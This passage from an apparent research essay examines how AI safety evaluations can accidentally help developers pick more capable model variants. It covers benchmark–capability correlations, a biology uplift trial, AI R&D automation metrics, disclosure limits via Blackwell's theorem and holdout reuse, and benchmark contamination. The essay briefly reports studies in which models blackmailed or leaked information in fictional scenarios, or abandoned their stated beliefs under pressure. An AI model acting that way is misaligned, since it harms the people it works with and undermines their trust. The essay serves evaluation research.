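| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.285 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.668 |
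| WMDP, biology | Hazardous knowledge, with more knowledge counted as less safe | −0.875 |

An evaluator who wants to avoid helping developers needs a measure whose correlation with general ability is near zero. A strongly negative correlation is as useful to a developer as a strongly positive one, because the developer can reverse the scores and use them to select stronger models. Ren and colleagues considered WMDP safe from safetywashing because stronger models get worse scores, but this objection applies to it. Among these models, scores on WMDP's biology questions were almost as informative about general ability as QuALITY scores, even though few customers want the knowledge those questions test.

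The size of the correlation determines how much a developer could gain. If a developer picks the best of ten variants using a measure whose correlation with general ability is r, and both the measure and ability are normally distributed, the expected gain in ability is 1.54|r| standard deviations. This is 1.35 for WMDP's biology questions and 0.44 for CrowS-Pairs.

These figures are probably too high for variants of a single model, which differ from each other much less than 26 models from different companies do. If the spread of ability shrinks to a fraction u of its original size and other influences on the score vary as much as before, a correlation of r becomes ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²). For u = 0.1, a correlation of 0.875 falls to 0.18. The true figure could be higher, because variants of one model share most of their training data, so the other influences would probably vary less too. Developers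 already have plenty of ordinary benchmarks for this purpose, so WMDP would probably add little.

Evaluators can sometimes lower the correlation by changing how they score a test. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy in the chat models Ren and colleagues tested, because it also includes a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. When they measured calibration error alone, the correlation was 0.201.

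*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU scores. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe, correlated at only 0.16. But specificity doesn't measure whether a model can recognise danger, so a model that called every record safe would have a perfect score.

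Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some safety properties do not improve with ability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty (whether a model sticks to what it believes under pressure) separately from accuracy (whether its beliefs are true). Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.873 with accuracy and −0.599 with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and a model's rating on Chatbot Arena. Wang and colleagues tested whether models avoided blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios, and found that more knowledgeable models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.44.

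These numbers are less certain than they look, because the samples of models are small. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between specificity and MMLU in their first nine models, but only 0.16 with 20. They also compared R-Judge with a test of harmful behaviour by agents. The correlation across all 18 models was 0.02, but a quarter of random groups of seven gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Finding no correlation between a new safety benchmark and ability in seven models is therefore very weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

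A bad test can also have a low correlation with ability, since scores decided by coin toss would have a correlation of about zero. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them safety benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Their designers may have understood the concept differently, or some of the tests may not work. BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for new models, but accuracy on it ranked models more like a test of reasoning than like other tests of bias. Ren and colleagues had already found a correlation of 0.768 between general ability and one version of BBQ, so the problem has been known for at least two years.

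Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% covered only risks their designers had defined in advance. A test unrelated to ability is of little use to developers, but it may not help regulators much either. Even a good honesty test, like other propensity evaluations, cannot replace a test of dangerous ability.

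### Studies with human participants

Evaluators can also use slower measures of dangerous ability, such as uplift studies, which compare what people can do with a model's help and what they can do with the tools they already have. An uplift study takes months, so a developer cannot repeat it for every training variant. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran what they describe as the largest and longest such trial in a physical laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

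Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and the people who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

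The main outcome was success in the three core tasks. Four people with access to the models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

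The trial was much less sensitive than the researchers had planned. They had expected success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. With so few actual successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

This insensitivity limits what a developer could do with the method. If one variant enabled 20% of novices to succeed and another 25%, a trial would need about 1,090 people per variant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A safety decision may need less precision. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends planning studies around the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold improvement. The upper end of Hong and colleagues' interval is well below that. Their trial could not establish whether the models helped a little, but it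 is fairly good evidence that the models did not make the average novice five times as successful. A determined attacker may be better than average at using a model.

Safety researchers learned something from the trial that they had not learned from faster tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them on biology problems solvable at a computer. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites another study in which a model multiplied the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus by 4.7. Such results might have led one to expect a large effect in the laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that experts' estimates of biological risk moved closer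 together after they saw the trial's results. They saw one another's forecasts at the same time, so the trial may not fully explain the change.

The main drawback for safety is delay. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR's account by one of its organisers, which is comparable with the cost of some biology benchmarks, but it took a team of four more than a year. Developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running, and the results came out six months after it ended.

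The results of Hong and colleagues' trial, which tested whether LLMs help novices in the lab, are already going out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list before assembling them. Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the model group as asking for the right materials, but many of them had also asked for wrong pieces. Only 29 went on to use the right pieces with the right method, and 12 of those succeeded. The models often gave bad advice at this stage. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect.

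METR proposes running such trials about every six months to check the faster tests that companies use at each release. This is reasonable if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, but it does not help with a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw it.

A slow study can also lead to fast tests. Rodriguez and colleagues chose the DNA task partly because it needs no laboratory and its answer is easy to check, which would also make it a good training task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using data from past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, with a formula like U = β₁BM₁ + … + βₙBMₙ, where U is the uplift, each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight estimated from the trials. Safety researchers would then have an answer within days. A developer could also estimate the uplift of every variant, but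 it would already have the benchmark scores and would learn only how much each one matters for harm.

### Automated AI research

These approaches work least well for automated AI research, because the dangerous ability is the one developers most want. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that the leading companies are openly trying to build it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. If AI systems can improve their successors, dangerous abilities of every kind may arrive sooner, and people may have less time to check the work.

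Some biology knowledge is useful only to an attacker, but research automation has no equivalent. A company can profit from a model that writes code, designs experiments or chooses between research ideas, whether or not the model can do the whole job, so proxy questions would also test something valuable. Measuring safety properties unrelated to ability would not show how close research is to being automated. A trial with human participants would still be slow, but it would measure how much more a researcher gets done with AI, which the company wants to know for planning.

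Chan and colleagues suggest testing models on safety research as well as capabilities research, to see which is improving faster. The comparison is directly relevant to whether safeguards will be ready in time, and few such tests exist. Tests of safety research would still partly measure skill at capabilities research, because a model that can run experiments on how to supervise AI can probably run experiments on how to make it stronger.

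They also propose measuring the company instead of the model. Five of their 14 metrics come from experiments on AI systems, and the other nine describe how a company works. These nine include how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems take part in high-stakes decisions, how many defects get into AI-produced work, and which actions an AI system may take without human approval. Others are the number of researchers, how the company divides its computing power among activities, and the share of research spending that goes to computing.

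None of these nine metrics scores a training variant; a fall in the number of researchers over a year, for example, doesn't help a developer choose between two checkpoints. Some of the metrics could still speed up development in other ways. A survey of where AI saves staff the most time also shows where it saves the least, and therefore what to automate next. Records of defects under different levels of human review could show a company where it can drop the review. Rivals could learn a company's priorities from how it divides its computing power. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report some metrics confidentially to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry.

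These measures don't give advance warning. A company's staff numbers and spending change only after it has begun to hand work over to AI, while tests of the model can show that this is about to become possible. The numbers are also ambiguous. Computing's share of spending could rise because chips have become more expensive, and staff numbers could fall because researchers have left for a competitor. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If AI systems take part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in their work become more common, the company has a problem with oversight, and an outsider can see this without learning anything about how the company trained its models. But someone still has to test the model to find out before the handover whether it could do the research, and any protection against helping developers has to come from limiting how detailed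 the result is or how many people see it.

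## Limiting what the result reveals

An evaluator who has to measure an ability that developers want can still control how much they learn from the result. The evaluator can add noise to the score, report only pass or fail, limit the number of tests or delay the answer. Each of these measures can also make the result less useful to the safety reader, meaning anyone who uses it to decide about safeguards. Evaluators can use decision theory to compare the developer's loss with the safety reader's.

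### What a result is worth to each reader

The value of a result to a reader is the best expected outcome the reader can get with it, minus the best expected outcome without it. Suppose the reader chooses an action a, the unknown facts are θ, and u(a, θ) measures how well the action turns out. The value of a result R is then

V(R) = E[maxₐ E(u(a, θ) | R)] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)].

In the first term, the reader sees R, updates their beliefs and takes the action that now looks best. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) calls this term the expected value of an information structure. V is zero if the reader would take the same action whatever the result.

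Suppose a developer has N variants, and variant i has ability L + qᵢ. L is the level that all the variants share, and qᵢ is the variant's own advantage, which is zero on average. The developer wants the most able variant. L is the same whichever one it picks, and before any test they all look alike, so the value of a result to the developer is

V_D = E[maxᵢ E(qᵢ | R)].

The safety reader, by contrast, must decide whether to require safeguards. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit, and a dangerous model without them does 5 units of harm. Without a result, the safety reader does better to skip the safeguards, for an expected loss of 0.5. With a perfect result, they require safeguards only when the model is dangerous, and the expected loss falls to 0.1. The result is therefore worth 0.4 units to them.

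There are four ways to bring V_D to zero and still leave the safety reader with something.

1. The developer has no variants to choose between. With N = 1 there is nothing to maximise over, and V_D = E[E(q₁ | R)] = E(q₁) = 0.
2. The result is the same for all the variants. If the evaluator reports only their average score, E(qᵢ | R) is the same for every i, so the developer has no reason to prefer one of them.
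3. The result comes after the choice. The developer can't make i depend on R, so the maximum moves outside the expectation and V_D = maxᵢ E(qᵢ) = 0.
4. The developer never sees the result. The algebra is the same as for a late result, but the developer can't use it for later models either.

The safety reader keeps the full 0.4 if the test covers the model the developer will release and the result arrives before the release. An average is worth less to them, because the variant the developer releases may score well above it. The evaluator should also report only one average for each group of variants, because a developer that gets the average of 16 variants and then the average of 15 of them can work out the missing variant's score by subtraction.

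Keeping the result from the developer is also harder than the algebra suggests, because if the safety reader demands safeguards, the developer can infer that the score was high.

### Why blurring can hurt the wrong reader

Evaluators often can't meet any of these four conditions, and the obvious alternative is to make the result less precise. The mathematician David Blackwell worked out how this affects different readers. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he called one experiment more informative than another if a reader could do at least as well with it in every possible decision problem. This is equivalent to the second experiment being a "garbling" of the first, meaning that someone who has the first result can produce the second by adding randomness, without looking at the facts again. Blackwell proved the equivalence for two possible states of the world in that paper, and proved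 it without restricting the number of possible outcomes in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

One half of the theorem is that blurring a result can't help any reader, because a reader with the sharp result could always blur it themselves and act on the blurred version. But some readers may lose more than others.

QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* contains a small numerical example that works well for two readers. Suppose a model is equally likely to have a dangerous ability or to lack it, and a test gives one of three results with these probabilities:

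| Model | Red | Amber | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the ability | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Lacks the ability | 10% | 30% | 60% |

To make the test less informative, the evaluator tosses a coin whenever the result is amber and reports red or green instead. A model with the ability now gets red 75% of the time, and a model without it 25% of the time.

Suppose the developer is deciding whether to keep a new training method, and gains 1 unit if the method produced the ability and loses 1 unit if it did not. Without a test result, the developer gains nothing on average by keeping the method. With the three-colour test, the developer keeps it after a red result and gains 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 on average. With the blurred test, the average gain is the same, 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25. Blurring doesn't reduce the developer's gain because an amber result left the odds at 50–50 and so didn't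 help with the decision.

The safety reader is deciding whether to allow a release that brings 1 unit of benefit if the model is harmless and 4 units of harm if it is dangerous. They should allow it only if the chance of danger is below 20%. A green result on the original test lowers that chance to 14%, and the test is worth 0.1 units to them. A green result on the blurred test lowers it only to 25%, so they would refuse the release whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing to them.

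The blurred result no longer helps the safety reader, but it is as useful to the developer as the full result. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) gives the general reason. A result's usefulness to a reader depends on how much of the remaining information is relevant to their decision, not on the total amount.

Blackwell's theorem also sets a minimum on what a report reveals, because any report that lets the safety reader make the right decision is at least as informative as the decision itself. If, in this example, the evaluator announces only whether the model may be released, the developer can still keep its training method whenever the answer is no, and again gains 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25. No rewording of the result can protect both readers' interests here, so the evaluator would have to change the timing or the number of variants.

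Blackwell's method can't rank most pairs of results, because neither is a blurred version of the other. This is true, for example, of a noisy score and an exact pass-or-fail result. To find out which helps a developer less, someone has to calculate it for a particular decision.

### A developer with 16 variants

Suppose a developer has 16 variants whose true abilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation (σ_q) of 2 points. A model becomes dangerous 8 points above the present average. The evaluator's test adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ_e.

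The developer picks the variant with the highest score. Its expected gain follows from the formula used earlier for private tests on Chatbot Arena, where m is 1.77 for 16 variants:

G = 1.77σ_q²/√(σ_q² + σ_e²).

The developer gains 3.5 points with no error, 1.77 × 4/√5 ≈ 3.2 points with σ_e = 1, and 1.77 × 4/√20 ≈ 1.6 points with σ_e = 4.

The noisier test halves the developer's gain, but it also makes the safety reader's errors much more common. Suppose the reader raises the alarm at any score more than 4 points above the average, halfway to the danger line. With σ_e = 1, an average model sets off a false alarm about once in 30,000 tests, and the reader misses a model exactly at the danger line just as rarely. With σ_e = 4, each error happens 16% of the time. Noise does less harm when the danger line is further from the average. If the line were 24 points above the average and the alarm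 again halfway, the rate of each error would be about 0.1%, even on the noisier test.

A developer that can repeat the test can reduce the noise by averaging. The average of n independent runs has an error of σ_e/√n, so 16 runs per variant cut the error from 4 to 1 and restore the gain to 3.2 points. This takes 256 runs in all, which the developer can afford if each costs a few dollars but would find hard to hide if each needs the evaluator's staff. Repeated runs also restore the safety reader's accuracy, so an evaluator could run the test many times, give the average only to the safety reader, and give the developer at most one noisy score per variant.

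This only works if the errors are independent across variants. Errors that all the variants share are the worst kind for this purpose. If a test scores every variant 4 points too low, the ranking stays the same and the developer loses nothing, while safety researchers believe the models are 4 points weaker than they are.

A pass mark works differently. Suppose the test is exact, but the developer learns only which variants score above a mark set t points above the average. If any pass, it picks one of them at random, and if none pass, it picks any variant. Let c = t/σ_q, let φ(c) be the height of the standard normal curve at c, and let p be the chance that a given variant passes. The expected gain simplifies to

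G = σ_q φ(c)[1 − (1 − p)¹⁵]/p.

If the mark is set at the average, c = 0 and p = 0.5, and the developer gains 1.6 points. If it is set at the danger line, c = 4 and p is about 0.00003, and the developer gains 0.004 points.

The safety reader learns very little from a pass mark at the average, because half the harmless variants pass it. A mark at the danger line shows exactly whether a model has crossed it but gives no early warning, because a model 1 point below the line gets the same result as a model 8 points below it. The evaluator can get some warning by lowering the mark. In the table, the average ability is assumed to rise by 2 points a month, and the warning is the time an average model takes to get from the mark to the danger line.

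| What the developer sees for each variant | Developer's gain (points) | What the safety reader gets from the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Score, error of 1 | 3.2 | Almost no mistakes; sees models approach the line |
| Score, error of 4 | 1.6 | Wrong 16% of the time with the alarm halfway |
| Average of 16 runs, each with an error of 4 | 3.2 | Same as for an error of 1 |
| Exact pass mark at the average | 1.6 | 4 months' warning, but half of all variants already pass |
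| Exact pass mark 2.2 points above | 2.9 | 2.9 months' warning |
| Exact pass mark 4 points above | 1.4 | 2 months' warning |
| Exact pass mark 6 points above | 0.13 | 1 month's warning |
| Exact pass mark 8 points above | 0.004 | No warning |

At this rate of progress, 0.13 points takes about two days of development and 1.4 points about three weeks. A month's warning is worth two days of acceleration if the safety reader uses the month to bring safeguards forward by more than two days. A second month of warning would accelerate development by almost three weeks more, which is much harder to justify.

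A pass mark helps the developer most when it is about 2.2 points above the average, where roughly one variant in seven passes. A yes-or-no answer there gives the developer 2.9 points, more than 80% of what it would gain from exact scores. Because the average rises, a mark that starts 8 points above it is only 2.2 points above it after about three months. The protection therefore wears off as the models approach the danger line, which is when the safety reader most needs the result.

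When the pass mark is far above the average, noise in the test makes the result reveal more. If the test has an error of 4 and the mark is 8 points above the average, the developer's gain is 0.84 points, about 200 times as much as with an exact test. The noise lifts some ordinary variants over the mark, and it lifts the better ones more often, so a pass is again evidence that a variant is slightly better. This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, which applies to noise added to the pass-or-fail result itself. Flipping some of those results at random could only lower the developer's gain. Noise added before the pass mark is applied can raise it, because the noisy result can't be produced from the exact pass-or-fail result alone.

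All these figures assume that the developer knows nothing beforehand. If it already has its own scores with an error of 1, it gains 3.2 points without the evaluator. Adding an outside test of equal quality with independent errors lowers the combined error to 0.71 and raises the gain to 3.3 points. An outside test with an error of 4 adds only 0.02 points. For a large developer with good internal tests, what matters is this added gain, which may be small even if the outside result is detailed.

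The assumption of a normal distribution is less safe. If one of the 16 training methods produces a gain of 10 points, only that variant passes a mark set at the danger line. The safety reader then learns that a dangerous model exists, but the developer also learns which method made the difference. A distant pass mark stops a developer from using the evaluator for routine tuning, but it can't hide a breakthrough from the developer without also hiding it from the safety reader.

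### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Computer scientists have studied a related problem in machine-learning competitions. Teams submit predictions, see how they score against hidden answers, and try again. After many attempts they may overfit, adapting to the peculiarities of those answers so that their scores rise without real improvement.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a team can use reported scores to raise its result by guessing. The team submits random guesses for a set of yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. After k submissions on n hidden answers, the combined submission beats chance by an amount proportional to √(k/n). Blum and Hardt simulated this attack with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The final submission scored well above chance on those 4,000 but no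 better than chance on the other 8,000.

Their remedy, the Ladder, compares each submission with the team's best so far. If the new error rate is lower by more than a margin η, the team sees the new rate, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it sees the old figure again. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so a team can set at most about 1/η new records, and everything it learns fits in a string of bits too short to reveal the hidden answers. The largest error in the published scores grows only as (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so thousands of further submissions make the scores only slightly less accurate. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the rankings hardly changed.

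*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) addresses a more general case, in which an analyst has some data to work on and checks findings against a hidden "holdout" set. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows.

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as the accuracy of a prediction rule.
2. The algorithm calculates its average on the analyst's own data and on the holdout, and compares the difference with a threshold that includes some random noise.
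3. If the difference is below the threshold, the algorithm returns the average from the analyst's own data, so the analyst learns only that the two are close.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, the algorithm returns the holdout average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 random variables that had no connection with the labels, so no rule could have a true accuracy above 50%. When an analyst used an ordinary holdout to help choose 500 of the variables, the reported accuracy was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true accuracy.

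Neither method stops a developer from choosing the best of its variants, because both are designed to give correct answers. Thresholdout guarantees that, until the budget runs out, every answer is very likely within a tolerance τ of the truth. A developer that picks the variant with the highest answer therefore gets one at most 2τ below the best. With the Ladder, the last variant to set a record is within η of the best, ignoring rounding. If η corresponds to 1 point in the 16-variant example and the test set is large, the developer still gains at least 2.5 of the possible 3.5 points.

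Thresholdout is based on the mathematics of differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing the individuals behind them. It limits how much the answers depend on any single test item. But a better variant does better on many items, and differential privacy preserves averages over many items. In a second experiment, Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the variables slightly predictive. The analyst using Thresholdout still found a good prediction rule, which they rightly count as a success for science.

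These methods may even help developers. An ordinary hidden test becomes less useful as developers overfit to it, and the Ladder keeps its scores reliable for longer. Blum and Hardt wondered whether the Ladder would encourage better submissions by requiring real improvements. An evaluator who wants to give safety readers a trustworthy score should still use such a method, but has to limit selection by other means.

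Capping the number of favourable answers doesn't work either. Dwork and colleagues describe a second algorithm, SparseValidate, which answers yes or no and stops after giving a set number of one of those answers. If an evaluator adapted it to stop after the first pass, a developer could submit its 16 variants in turn and keep the first to pass. The developer needs only one variant, so its expected gain would be the same as if it had seen all 16 results.

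### How much one observation can add

It might seem that an evaluator could simply count the bits of information in a result and keep the number low. Control theory has a theorem of this kind. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measured a controller's success by how far it reduces the entropy, or uncertainty, of a system's final state. Entropy is measured in bits, and n equally likely possibilities have log₂ n of them. They proved that

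ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

ΔH_closed is the entropy reduction achieved by a controller that observes the system, ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without observing it, and I(X; C) is the information that the controller's state C carries about the system's initial state X. Each bit of information the controller observes therefore lets it reduce entropy by at most one bit beyond ΔH_open.

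The simplest example in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) is a system that is in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, and a controller that can either leave it alone or flip it. A blind controller achieves nothing, because the state is just as random after a flip. A controller that sees the state can always bring it to 0, so it gains one bit of control from one bit of information. Touchette and Lloyd also read the bound in the other direction, as the least information a controller must have gathered to achieve a given advantage over a blind one.

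Suppose a developer has 16 variants, one of which is the best, and can only reorder them to try to put that one first. If each variant is equally likely to be the best, the developer's uncertainty about its position is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. One yes-or-no answer about the whole group can remove at most 1 bit on average. If the answer shows that the best variant is among the first eight, the developer's chance of picking it rises from 1 in 16 to 1 in 8.

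The bound is less useful for designing evaluations than it looks, because developers want ability, and results that carry more bits don't always give them more of it. Sixteen scores with an error of 4 carry 8 log₂(1 + 4/16), or about 2.6 bits, about the variants. Exact pass-or-fail results with the pass mark set at the average carry 16 bits, but the developer gains 1.6 points from either. Raising the pass mark by 2.2 points cuts the information to about 9 bits but raises the gain to 2.9 points.

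A few bits can also be worth far more than their number suggests. In *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock?*, Wentworth showed that a one-for-one limit does not hold when success means steering the outcome towards any of many possible goals. The counterexample is a channel that can carry a million-bit message but is locked with a random 50-bit password. Someone who has to guess the password can send about a billionth of a bit on average, while someone who knows it can send the whole million. A developer could be in a similar position if it has the money and computing power for a very large training run and needs to know only which of two methods to use.

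Touchette and Lloyd's bound also compares an informed controller with a blind one, but developers usually know something already. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes a game that shows why this matters. A computer picks a random string of 5 bits, and the player enters a guess. The computer outputs all zeros if the guess is right and its own string otherwise. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. The output has 4.94 bits of uncertainty if the player sees nothing, 4.85 if they see one bit of the string, 4.63 if they see two, and none if they see all five. The last three bits therefore remove an average of more than one bit of uncertainty each. By the same reasoning, a small leak can help a developer more if it already has most of the answer than if it has none.

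So evaluators have to ask what the developer could use a result to decide. They shouldn't treat a low number of bits as evidence that the result is safe to share.

### Rules for evaluators

The most effective rule is to test only finished models, after the developer has committed to one of them. Commitment matters more than the number of tests, because even a single test gains the developer 0.7 points if it can test one of its 16 variants with an error of 1 and switch to an untested one when the score is below average. The evaluator can prevent this by recording, before the test begins, exactly which model the developer intends to release. The developer can still respond to a bad result by adding safeguards or cancelling the release. If it substitutes another model, the evaluator has to test that one too and count the substitution as a choice between variants.

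Testing only finished models provides no early warning. A company can use a model internally for months before it is finished, and a dangerous model can do damage during that time. A reasonable compromise is to test one checkpoint on each of several dates fixed before training starts, without testing any alternative version alongside it. Safety researchers can then follow the trend. The developer learns whether the run as a whole is going well, which might affect a decision to stop it, but not which of several methods to prefer.

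If an evaluator has to test several variants, the developer should get only a pass or a fail, with the pass mark set at least three standard deviations above the variants' average. In the 16-variant example, this limits the gain to 0.13 points. The evaluator should repeat the test privately until the score is precise before comparing it with the pass mark. The developer must not choose the pass mark or ask for a second one, because each further answer can halve the range in which a score might lie. As models improve, the evaluator has to recheck the distance between the average and the pass mark, and switch to testing only finished models once the two are too close. This rule is hard to apply because it depends on σ_q, the spread between variants, which outsiders usually don't know and the developer has little reason to reveal.

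Query limits help less than one might expect, because the first few tests are the most valuable. With an error of 1, a developer gains 0.7 points from testing one variant, 1.9 from testing four and 3.2 from testing all 16. With an error of 4, testing four gains 0.9 points. A limit has to count repeated runs, since these remove the noise, and apply to the company as a whole. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of hidden answers the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Extra accounts would defeat a query limit even more directly, because each would bring a new allowance of tests. Arena's private testing runs counter to such a limit.

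A delayed result can still help a developer choose its next model, even when it arrives too late for the current one. Suppose a share ρ of each variant's advantage comes from methods that the developer can reuse. A late result is then worth ρ times as much for the next model as it would have been for the current one. With an error of 1 and ρ = 0.5, the late result is still worth 1.6 points. A longer delay lowers ρ as methods go out of date, but it also makes the result less useful for safety. If ability rises by 2 points a month, a three-month-old result is 6 points behind, which is most of the distance to the danger line in this example. Delay therefore makes sense only for the developer's copy of the result, and an evaluator who can't delay that copy without delaying the safety reader's should use a pass mark instead.

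## Keeping the test material out of training

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It inflates the model's score, so safety researchers can't tell whether a high result comes from ability or memory. It is also common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of contamination in about half of the 31 models they tested in 2024. Much of it is accidental, because developers collect training text in bulk from the web, where many tests are available.

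The table lists ways evaluators can protect a test, roughly in order of strength, though hashed answers are a special case because the questions stay public.

| Protection | What it hides, and from whom | Whom or what the evaluator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Marker string in every file | Nothing | Developers, to filter out the marked files |
| Small public sample, the rest held back | Most of the test, from the public | Developers whose models take the test, because they receive the questions |
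| Tests run only on the evaluator's machines | The whole test, from everyone else | The evaluator's own security |
| Answers published only as hashes | The answers, from anyone who can't guess them | The difficulty of guessing |
| Secure hardware | The test from the developer, and the model from the evaluator | The chip maker and the cloud company |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The model, from the evaluator | Developers, because they see the questions |

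### Marker strings

A marker string, often called a canary, is a unique sequence of characters that evaluators put in their test files. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. If a finished model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the files. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) cites BIG-bench as an example, a large public collection of tests with a marker in each task. Some developers also look for runs of 13 words that appear in both the test and the training data, which can catch copies that have lost their marker.

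Markers work only if developers act on them. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that markers do not stop a developer that wants to train on the test to raise its score.

A marker can also help trace a leak. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, has the same 28-character marker in its public files and its unpublished questions. If a model reproduces the marker and its developer never had the public files, the private questions must have leaked. But it is hard to show that a developer never had files that anyone can download, so a separate marker for the private questions would be better evidence. The benchmark's maintainers also count near matches, because a model may remember the marker imperfectly. The threshold for a near match needs to be strict, since a model could guess 22 of the 28 characters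 from the benchmark's name and the word "canary".

A watermark, like a marker, can reveal training on the test but can't prevent it, though a watermark is harder to remove. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes rewording test questions so that the choice of words follows a hidden statistical pattern, then checking whether a model has learned it. The researchers tried this on small models they had deliberately contaminated. Llama 3 models scored about as well on the reworded questions as on the originals, so the watermark did not spoil the test.

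### Holding back the questions

An evaluator can publish a few sample questions, so that outsiders can judge what the test is like, and keep the rest private. This prevents most accidental contamination from the web. But the developer of a tested model can still see the private questions, because evaluators usually reach commercial models through the developer's servers, where the questions arrive as plain text. Many developers promise not to log them. Trask and colleagues warn that developers can break these promises by accident, and an outsider has no good way to check.

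The dispute over FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, was about a developer that had access to much more than the questions. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming its sponsor. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25% on it, up from about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, but did not say what access OpenAI had to the problems.

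In January 2025, after contributors and other researchers had raised concerns, Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had both the problems and the solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. OpenAI would receive those 50 problems without the solutions. Withholding only the solutions protects less than withholding the problems too, because a company with good mathematicians could solve the problems itself.

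Epoch AI's contract barred it from naming OpenAI publicly without OpenAI's permission, but allowed it to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was funding the work. Many of the mathematicians did not know this. In reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that it should have made openness with contributors a condition of the deal, and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

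There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a developer can use a test to choose between training variants without breaking a promise not to train on it. An OpenAI employee said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, which would rule out this use too, but outsiders could not verify the claim.

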